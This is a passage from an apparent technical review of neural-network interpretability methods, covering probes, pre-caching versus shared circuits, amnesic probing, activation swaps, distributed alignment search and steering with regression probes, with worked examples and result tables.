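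Linear probes recovered the relevant squares better than the irrelevant ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. To find out why the network represented the irrelevant squares at all, Rofin and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. At each update, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the probe's reading of a square towards its value in the finished network, then added up these movements over the run. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. Positive numbers mean movement towards the final value.

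| Part of the gradient | Squares relevant to the next move | Squares irrelevant to the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, as expected if they don't help with the next move. The other two parts are positive, and the shared part is probably the larger. At the midpoints of the intervals, the shared part contributes 6.4 of the total of 7.2, pre-caching contributes 1.8, and the direct part subtracts 1.0. The network therefore seems to represent these squares mainly because it uses the same weights at positions where they do matter.

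The intervals come from a single training run, so they don't include variation between networks. To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. The split varied considerably between positions, and the direct part generally became less important relative to pre-caching later in the game.

Although the pre-cached part is small, the network did worse without pre-caching. Under myopic training, the same architecture learned less stably and never performed as well, and probes recovered much less of the board. Myopic training blocks preparation at every position, including preparation that would count as shared in the table. It also removes any intermediate features the network needs to work out the board.

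### Stories and a larger language model

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on short children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.12 in Wu and colleagues' much larger network. The difference shows that the myopia gap depends on more than model size. Part of the difference may come from how Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient. In their version, later errors can't train the weights that turn earlier states into keys and values, so those weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. Their models also trained for only 1,000 steps, and the myopic ones might have caught up somewhat with more training.

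Probes for parts of speech and for grammatical relations between words did about as well on the myopic models as on the normal ones, despite the myopic models' higher loss. In the normal models, the direct part of the gradient also contributed more to these features than pre-caching did. The one exception among the tested features was a token's position in the original story, which the model had to infer because it received only a 64-token excerpt. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the direct part did.

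Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting latent states into simpler components, had found about 14,600 features in one layer. They removed each feature at a token where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The ratio of the total change at later tokens to the change at the next token indicates how delayed the feature's effect is. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were especially common at both extremes. The ratio was about 13,700 for a feature related to class and method definitions in programs, and 0.002 for one related to scripts and stylesheets in web pages.

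They then tested whether features with delayed effects make future tokens readable from a latent state. They trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead and compared the directions the maps relied on with the direction of each feature. Features with more delayed effects tended to align less with the maps. A probe that predicts future tokens may therefore rely mostly on features the model uses for its next token, consistent with the breadcrumbs explanation. However, these maps would miss any pre-cached features that affect only combinations of future tokens.

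### What retraining adds to a probe

A feature can therefore be decodable, irrelevant to the present output and useful later, even if training didn't put it there for later use. In the worked task, where the answer after the question mark is a XOR b, suppose a linear probe reads the XOR with 100% accuracy during the second filler. The next filler letter is random, so the XOR doesn't help predict it. The probe's accuracy is consistent with two explanations. The network may compute the XOR early because training to reduce errors on the answer favored doing so. Or it may have learned to fetch both bits and compare them at the question mark, and its shared weights may do the same at every filler letter, where the result isn't used.

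A researcher can distinguish these cases by training new networks with the gradients or the weights restricted, then running the same probe on the second filler of each.

| Training | What could still make the XOR readable in the filler |
|---|---|
| Normal | Pre-caching, circuit sharing or accidental mixing of the two bits |
| Separate weights from the question mark onward | Pre-caching or accidental mixing |
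| Myopic | Circuit sharing or accidental mixing |
| Myopic, with separate weights | Accidental mixing |

A transformer could learn to answer correctly in all four conditions, because at the question mark it can attend to both bits and compute their XOR there. Pre-caching would be the likely reason if the XOR was readable with separate weights but not with myopic training, while circuit sharing would be the likely reason if it was readable with myopic training but not with separate weights.

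This is a cleaner test than natural text allows, because a feature that refers to a future word may also help with the present one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models the text "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B, the largest model in their main experiments, represents "accountant" at this point, which helps it predict "an" rather than "a" as the next word. Although "accountant" comes later, errors in predicting "an" alone could have trained the model to represent it. Hanna and Ameisen also note that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though this counting requires no planning.

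*Where's the Plan?* raises a similar doubt about its rhyme probe. If the line break attends strongly to the last word of the first line, its state will contain information about the rhyme, even if the model never uses the information from that position.

Retraining a restricted network shows what the original network could have done without a mechanism, but only indirectly what it did, because the restricted network may solve the task in a different way. Repeating the original run and splitting its gradients avoids this problem, but requires the exact starting weights and data order. The totals are also approximate, because they treat each update as a small step. Both methods explain only how a feature arose, and its use can change afterwards. A later position may come to rely on a feature that first appeared at an earlier position through shared weights, and a network may stop using a feature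 that it originally learned to prepare.

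## Does a failed probe show that the information is missing?

If a probe does no better than guessing, the network may have lost the information or never stored it. The result may also be a false negative, meaning that the information is there but the probe didn't find it. Behaviour can sometimes show which explanation is correct. For example, if a recurrent agent reliably turns the correct way at the end of the T-maze but a probe can't find the signal halfway along, the signal was there and the probe missed it.

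### A probe that is too simple

When Pasukonis and colleagues tried to predict the wall layout of the Memory Maze from a network's state, a linear probe did poorly. Adding layers to the probe improved its accuracy, but layers beyond the fourth helped little. They explain that the probe had to take the agent's position into account, which a linear probe can't do.

For example, suppose an agent is in cell 1 or cell 3 of a row of three, and its state has one entry for whether there is a wall immediately to its left and another for its right. To tell whether cell 2 is a wall, a probe must use the "right" entry when the agent is in cell 1 and the "left" entry when it is in cell 3. A linear probe can't switch between them, because its weight on each entry doesn't change with the agent's position.

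Researchers often choose linear probes to approximate what later parts of a network could read. But *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) points out that most transformations between layers are nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore underestimate what the next layer could use. In the worked task, where the answer is a XOR b, a linear probe may fail to read the XOR when the two bits are stored separately, even though the next layer could easily combine them.

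### Labels that differ from the network's own

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, giving it only the lists of moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. But when they trained linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, the error never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear.

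In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Two-layer | 98.7% |
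| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If +1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = m × t

A disc's colour is the XOR of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. A network can store both of these, and a linear probe for colour will still fail. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would be about 76.5% accurate. The linear probes for colour scored close to that, so they had probably learned little more than which squares were empty. On Black's turns alone, a linear probe for colour should have worked, because "mine" then always means black.

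Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests that the network itself uses the categories "mine" and "yours". Such representations also occur in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board.

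### Information at another position

In a transformer, a probe may fail because the information is at a position other than the one probed. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct retrieves such information when it is needed. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a different container with a drink, and the model must then answer what one of them believes a container holds.

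The model answers using a mechanism called a lookback. It makes two copies of a reference, such as "the first drink in the story". One, the address, is stored with the drink at the drink's own token. The other, the pointer, is stored at the last token of the prompt. Attention uses the pointer as a query and the addresses as keys, and copies the drink with the matching address to the last token. An earlier lookback uses the character and container in the question to determine which drink the pointer should refer to.

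Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's state from one run of the model into another to find out what it contained at each layer. In one example, the original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. The other story had different drinks, and the correct answer was the first one, tea. When they copied the state from a layer after 56 of the other story's run into the original's, the model answered "tea", so the state already contained the drink. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", so the state must have referred to the first drink without specifying what it was.

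A probe for the drink at the last token in layer 40 would therefore probably fail, even though the model is about to answer correctly. A probe at the same place should succeed if it tests whether the answer is the first or second drink, and so should a probe for the drink at the drink's own token.

Even interventions can miss information that depends on two places at once. In some stories, a sentence stated whether one character could see what the other did. Changing the states at that sentence in layers 10 to 23 affected the answer, as did changing the states at the question and answer after layer 31. In the layers between, only changing both together affected the answer, because the pointer and the address had to match. A researcher who tested one place at a time might have concluded that the information disappeared for several layers.

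Information can also be spread across layers. For the Random–Random–XOR process, Shai and colleagues recovered the belief geometry only when they concatenated activations from different layers. A failed probe on one transformer state is therefore evidence only about that state.

### Steering where decoders find nothing

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task when added to the model's latent state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed such vectors by taking the average state for prompts with examples of a task and subtracting the average state for prompts without them. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

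Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output head to the latent states of earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked more than 10% of the time, but the lens stayed below 10% at every layer, even when a correct token anywhere in its top ten counted as a success. For capitals in the base Llama-3.1-8B, steering gave the correct answer 88% of the time, and the lens at most 5.6%.

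Steering shows that the model can work out the capital from what the state contains, such as the name of the country. It doesn't show that the unsteered state already contained the capital. Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without the function vector, and the model may not have looked up the capital until the vector made it do so. Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions, partly because the output head converts the vectors into unrelated tokens.

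The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities, so it should find any answer the model is about to output. Yet even after steering, the lens found the right token for capitals in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. This is probably because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored on one particular token in the first position.

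Some of the lens's failures were false negatives, because a two-layer probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the right answer was among the probe's top ten predictions 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the lens and 34.6% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

The control also prevented false positives. When the task was to name an object's usual colour, the probe scored 82% to 88% on the six models, but the control scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them, whatever the object is.

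Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried, but some are stronger evidence of absence than others. Three involve object colours, where the control's score leaves almost no room for a real signal to appear. In the fourth, which involves synonyms, Nadaf tested the probe on words it had not seen in training. Many of their synonyms may also have been absent from the training labels, and the probe could not have learned to predict any that were. The fifth, first letters in the base Llama model, is better evidence of absence because the same kind of probe did find first letters in Gemma.

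### Codes that change during a delay

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they study human working memory, the short-term storage of information for a task. In *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016) asked people to remember two items from different categories (words, faces or directions of motion). A cue showed which item would be tested first. A second cue then showed which item would be tested second, and it could be either one. The item not cued first was therefore deferred information, with a 50% chance of being needed later.

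After the first cue, a classifier trained on brain scans could still detect the cued item, but its evidence for the uncued item fell to the same level as for a category that wasn't in the trial. If the second cue pointed to that item, the evidence returned. In further experiments, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and applied a single magnetic pulse to the brain during the first delay. The uncued item briefly became decodable again. The pulse also made people more likely to mistake the uncued item for the one they were supposed to compare.

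Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, used a bright flash instead of a magnetic pulse. Nineteen people remembered the angles of two striped patterns and knew which one would be tested first. Decoding of the other pattern fell to chance during the delay, but the brain's response to the flash contained information about both patterns, with less about the one tested second. Classifiers trained on the activity when the patterns first appeared did not work on the response to the flash, or vice versa.

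The way a network encodes information can also change over time. A probe trained on states from just after the first input may score at chance ten tokens later, even though a new probe trained on the later states would succeed. Training a separate probe at every step avoids this problem.

Both groups interpret their results as evidence that the brain can store information without sustained activity, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. Schneegans and Bays dispute this kind of inference in *Restoration of fMRI decodability does not imply latent working memory states* (2017). They modeled working memory using only sustained activity and simulated a task in which people remember locations and a later cue shows which one matters. Decodability returned after the cue in the simulation, a result that other researchers had treated as evidence for storage without sustained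 activity.

A decoder can miss activity that is continuous but weak. Suppose that an item shifts the measured signal up or down by 5% of the noise's standard deviation. The best classifier would be right only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a few hundred trials. If a cue made the same activity ten times stronger, accuracy would rise to 69%, even though the way the brain stored the item hadn't changed.

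The simulation models a cue, so it doesn't directly explain the other two experiments, which used a magnetic pulse and a flash. But on either account, the brain still held the item when the decoder scored at chance. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* (Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers, 2020) calls an item "functionally latent" if a person is keeping it in memory but doesn't need it for the next action, and treats how the brain stores it as a separate question.

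Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network without measurement noise. Weak signals can still be hard to find, because variation from the other features in the latent state acts as noise for the probe.

### When the information is really gone

A low probe score may also correctly show that the information is missing. In the worked task, a network with a minimal belief state discards a and b as soon as it has computed their XOR. Something similar may happen in Llama's lookbacks, where information about the character and container in the question reaches the last token and is then replaced by the answer.

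A network can produce correct outputs without representing everything a researcher expects. In the second half of an Othello game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

Rose and colleagues tested for absence directly by also applying a pulse after the second cue, when people no longer needed the uncued item. This time the item did not become decodable. The data were 3.4 times as likely if the pulse had no effect as if it had one, which is only moderate evidence for no effect. But the experiment had a positive control, because the same method had revealed the uncued item in the same people earlier in the trial, when they might still need it.

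One weakness was that the item had also been in memory for longer by the second pulse. Fulvio and Postle addressed this confound in a follow-up, *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory* (2020), and concluded that time was not the reason. Wolff and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with 30 people. When participants learned from a cue that they could forget one of the two patterns, the response to the flash contained information about the pattern they still needed but no detectable trace of the other.

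To show convincingly that a recurrent network in the worked task does not hold *a* during the second filler, a researcher needs several things, starting with a ceiling, the score a probe could reach if the network had kept *a*. In this task the ceiling is 100%. In the large Memory Maze, even the network trained on the wall layouts scored well below 100%, so a score below 100% there does not prove forgetting.

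She also needs a positive control. The same kind of probe, trained on the same number of sequences, should read a with almost perfect accuracy during the first filler, when the network must still be storing it. It should also read a XOR b from the same states where it fails to read a. To measure the probe's sensitivity, she can add a small vector to the recorded states, pointing one way when a is 1 and the opposite way when a is 0, and shrink it until the probe no longer detects it. She should also try a nonlinear probe, in case the state stores b and a XOR b on separate directions.

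Finally, the score needs a confidence interval. If the probe scores 50.3% on 10,000 held-out sequences, the 95% interval runs from about 49.3% to 51.3%. If no other classifier could do better than 51.3%, the state would contain at most 0.026 bits about a:

I(a; h) ≤ 1 − 2 × (1 − 0.513) = 0.026

where h is the latent state. A score of 50% on only 100 sequences would be much weaker evidence, because its interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

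## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can accurately read a variable that the network ignores, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of probing. To find out whether the network uses the variable, a researcher has to change the latent state and see whether the output changes. If the information only matters later, she also has to check the output at a later step than the one where she changed the state.

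### When to look for the effect

In the worked task, the answer after the question mark is a XOR b. Suppose a researcher changes the network's stored value of a from 0 to 1 at the fourth filler letter. The next letter is random whatever a is, so the network's prediction for it should stay the same. The network's answer should flip 14 tokens later, at the question mark. If she scored only the next prediction, she would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a. That prediction is still worth recording, because if it changes, the edit has disturbed something other than a.

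She must make the change before the last layer's output, because later positions can't read that output. Even then, the edit may not affect a transformer's answer, because the question mark's position can still read the original *a* from the first position. This would show that the network doesn't rely on the edited filler position, but the network may still use *a*.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a different criterion. It counts a feature as planning for a future word only if suppressing the feature removes that word and also affects the words before it. For example, a model that is going to end a line with "night" has to choose words that lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered rhyme features, the words before the rhyme changed more than they would from random sampling in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in two smaller models.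 The rhyme information in the larger models was therefore not purely deferred, because it also affected earlier outputs.

### Removing the variable

In amnesic probing, the researcher erases a variable from the latent states and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the latent states.
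2. Remove the directions the classifier relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing each state h with h − (w·h)w, so that all states have the same value along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited states to the rest of the network and compare its outputs with the original ones.

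Removing many directions could harm the network whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In another control, they gave the network the correct label back and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that label is enough to explain the damage.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose latent states have 768 dimensions. Before they removed anything, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

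| Variable removed | Number of directions | Probe accuracy before removal (guessing) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
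| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them from BERT's last layer did not hurt its predictions. Only the output head reads that layer, so this shows only that BERT did not need the boundaries for its final step. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict and removed the boundaries from earlier layers, removing them from the middle layers had the largest effect.

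One weakness of amnesic probing as a test for relation variables is that it removes only what a linear classifier can find. If the network holds a and b on separate directions, a linear probe for a XOR b may score at chance, and the procedure would stop before removing anything. A later layer could still combine the two bits, although Elazar and colleagues argue that a network can't use a variable that a probe can't predict.

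The other weakness is that successful removal looks like general damage. Without a, the network in the worked task would have to guess, so its accuracy would fall to 50%, as it would if the edit had ruined the network's whole memory.

### Swapping in a value from another input

Swapping latent states between runs tests a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies all or part of a latent state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention.

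Suppose a and b are both 0 in the base input and both 1 in the source input, so the correct answer is 0 for each. If the researcher copies only the source's stored value of a during the first filler, the network should combine it with the base's b and answer 1. Neither run would give that answer on its own, and a damaged network would give it only about half the time.

The same swap during the second filler can distinguish a network that stores the XOR from one that stores both bits. If the network has already computed the XOR and will use it for the answer, the answer should stay 0 when a changes. If it still holds both bits and will compare them at the question mark, the answer should change to 1.

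In a recurrent network, copying the whole state would show nothing new, because it is equivalent to running the network on the source's earlier tokens followed by the base's later ones. Only swapping part of the state is informative. In a transformer, even swapping the whole state at one position is informative, because the network could have read the information from somewhere else.

*Where's the Plan?* reports a delayed test of this kind. The researchers took pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the latent state at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". On average, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break.

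Linear probes could predict the rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that state. Copying one layer's state there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of its completions. Copying all layers' states there changed it in 67% of completions for Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% for the 13 other models. The larger of those 13 did change their rhyme when the state at the last word of the first line was copied instead, so they must have been getting the rhyme from that word's state.

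In Gemma-3-27B, swaps at the last word stopped working around layer 30, where swaps at the line break began to work. Copying the outputs of only five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. These rates come from five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, and the 95% interval for the 63% rate runs from 48% to 78%.

Many swap experiments measure only the immediate output. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on data from a process with four hidden states, then grouped the models' latent states into four clusters. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the hidden state, swapping in a latent state from a different cluster changed the next-token prediction much more than swapping in one from the same cluster. This difference almost disappeared when the tokens gave little evidence. The swaps were in the last layer, which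 no later position can read, so they could not have revealed a delayed effect.

### Nudging a recurrent network at the subject

An early delayed test used subject-verb agreement. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network reads the singular noun "estimate" and needs its number four words later. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained linear probes to read the number from the hidden state and memory cell of an LSTM language model. They paused the LSTM just after the subject, changed its activations slightly to move the probes' predictions towards the correct number, and let it continue.

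In the example sentence, the log probability of "in" changed only from −1.243 to −1.268, and that of "2003" from −3.951 to −3.970. The effect was larger at the verb. Before the change, the LSTM scored the wrong form, "suggest", only 0.055 higher than "suggests". Afterwards, it scored "suggests" 0.745 higher. Probes on later states also became more accurate, so the change persisted as the LSTM processed more words.

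Accuracy on the verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 natural sentences, a gain of three, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar, a gain of 18. The nonsense result is better evidence because it comes from more sentences. Every change to the state was towards the correct grammatical number, so a useful further check would be to push the state towards the wrong number and see whether the verb changes to match.

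### Learning which direction to swap

The direction a probe finds is the one that best predicts the variable, which may not be the one the network uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a direction whose swap has the predicted effect. For a single direction d of length 1, the swap is

h' = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base) d

The researcher writes down the variables she thinks the network computes and works out what the output should be after each swap. She then keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts d by gradient descent until the actual outputs match the expected ones as closely as possible. For variables that take up several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the latent space and swaps several of the rotated coordinates.

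*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates why the rotation matters with a small network that computes whether two bits, p and q, are both 1. The network stores the bits in two neurons, rotated by 20 degrees, and outputs "true" if the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1) the neurons are (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Copying p from the second input into the first should give "true", but copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", because each neuron mixes both bits. Rotating the state back by 20 degrees puts each bit in its own coordinate, and copying the coordinate for p then gives "true".

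Geiger and colleagues also used DAS to test whether networks store a relation or its two inputs. In one task, a small network had to report whether the objects matched in both pairs or neither, as opposed to just one. In up to 99% of cases, swapping a learned part of its state changed the output as if the first pair's relation had changed. They then searched within that part for the identity of the first object, but swapping what they found gave the predicted output only about 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. This part of the state therefore seems to store the relation but not the objects' identities.

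The result was different for a BERT model that judged whether one word, such as "dog", implies another, such as "mammal". Swapping the representation that supposedly stored this relation worked perfectly, but the same kind of search within that representation found the identity of the individual word with 97% to 98% accuracy. The representation therefore stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Neither experiment tests memory, because the inputs in these tasks arrived together, but the second search would work equally well on the second filler of the worked task.

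DAS is such a flexible search that it needs a control, just as a probe does. On untrained networks, it had no success when the hidden layer was small, but it increasingly succeeded when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) applies distributed alignment search (DAS) to a task with deferred information. The network reads between 1 and 20 tokens, then a trigger, and must output the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. The next output is the same whether three or seven responses remain, so the exact count matters only later. Swapping in a different count should therefore change when the sequence ends. The recurrent networks kept a single count that rose before the trigger and fell after it. Two-layer transformers without position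 information recomputed the count from all the tokens at every step, so they had no running count to swap.

### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

Giulianelli and colleagues' probes found directions that worked, but even a nearly perfect probe can fail to find one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compared ordinary linear regression, ridge regression and DAS on the Mess3 transformer, from which Shai and colleagues had recovered belief states. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error.

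Emneby and colleagues weighted all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens by their probability. To steer with a probe, they made the smallest change to the latent state that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for that belief. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after steering | Variance of the activations along the directions found | Angle to the DAS directions |
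|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

The ordinary probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, but steering with it barely changed the output. The ridge probe's reading error was 42 times as large, but its steering error was about 110 times smaller.

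To explain this, Emneby and colleagues work with the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let z_j be the position of sample j along one component and f_j its target value, both measured from their averages. Because the components are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each. The weight w on this component minimises

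Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ z_j² + λ) = Σ z_j f_j. Dividing by the number of samples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Without the penalty, a component along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second component has over 99% of the squared weight although it contributes almost nothing to the prediction. With the penalty set so that λ/n is 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.001.

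This strongly affects steering. The smallest edit that raises the unpenalised probe's reading by 1 moves the state by 0.1 along the quiet component and 0.005 along the loud one. For the penalised probe, the smallest such edit moves the state by 2.0 along the loud component. If the network uses the loud component, only the second edit will change its output much.

Chance alone can produce such covariances. If a component is unrelated to the target, its sample covariance with the target is typically σ_z σ_f/√n, where n is the number of samples and σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the component's variance gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

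Sampling noise can't explain the Mess3 result, because the data included every sequence. Emneby and colleagues don't say where the small covariances come from, but a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight. Testing on held-out data didn't reveal the problem either. When they fitted the probes on 80% of the data, the ordinary probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on the rest, yet steering with it still had almost no effect.

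#### Birth years in a language model

They also tested Llama-2-7B on the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", and the output was the average decade digit, weighted by the model's probabilities. They swapped two people's values along each method's direction at layer 8, on the last token of the name. If the model uses that direction, the output should move to the other person's decade.

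| Method | Error in reading the birth year | Squared error in decades after the swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any swap, the error would be 13.7. Here, held-out data did reveal a problem with the ordinary probe, whose reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary probe's inert components worked in combination. They used DAS to search the 100 with the most weight for a direction that changed the output, and found none.

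Ridge regression's weights depend on how each direction relates to the target, not only on its variance. With a very large penalty, each component's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, so a high-variance component unrelated to the target still gets almost no weight. The best ridge probe on Llama put little weight on the highest-variance component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that along the probe's own direction.

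The paper proves that ordinary regression is prone to this failure, but not that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses. Even the best direction on Llama, the only language model tested, left more than 45% of the error. The choice of ridge probe also depended on interventions, because λ was chosen by its steering error. The theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers.

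In the Mess3 experiment, the belief determines the next-token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test deferred information. Emneby and colleagues also made their edits at the final normalisation step, which only the output head can read. Random–Random–XOR would be a better process for a delayed test, since many of its beliefs differ only in what they imply for later tokens, but the edit would have to be in an earlier layer. The Llama experiment is closer to a delayed test, because later positions can read layer 8 and the decade comes several tokens after the name. But a birth year is a single fact that the model recalls from training, so the experiment doesn't show how networks store relations between inputs.

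### When a swap creates its own effect

A successful swap can also mislead, because it may create a state that the network never produces by itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

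If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, swapping the value along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the swap had changed the stored input. But the swap worked by switching on the second unit, which the network never uses in real runs. The value copied along that direction does occur in real runs, so copying only such values, as Emneby and colleagues did on Llama, doesn't rule out this problem.

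Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences that name two people, say that one of them gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be the other person's. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the hidden neurons of one layer. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, although swapping all the neurons in that layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, with the reduction falling from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they argue that swaps there are less prone to the illusion.

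*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, swapping along a direction d changes the output by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if the other directions together change the output the opposite way.

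For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and swapping only the perpendicular component changes it by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping only the component along the halfway direction changes the output by 0.5.

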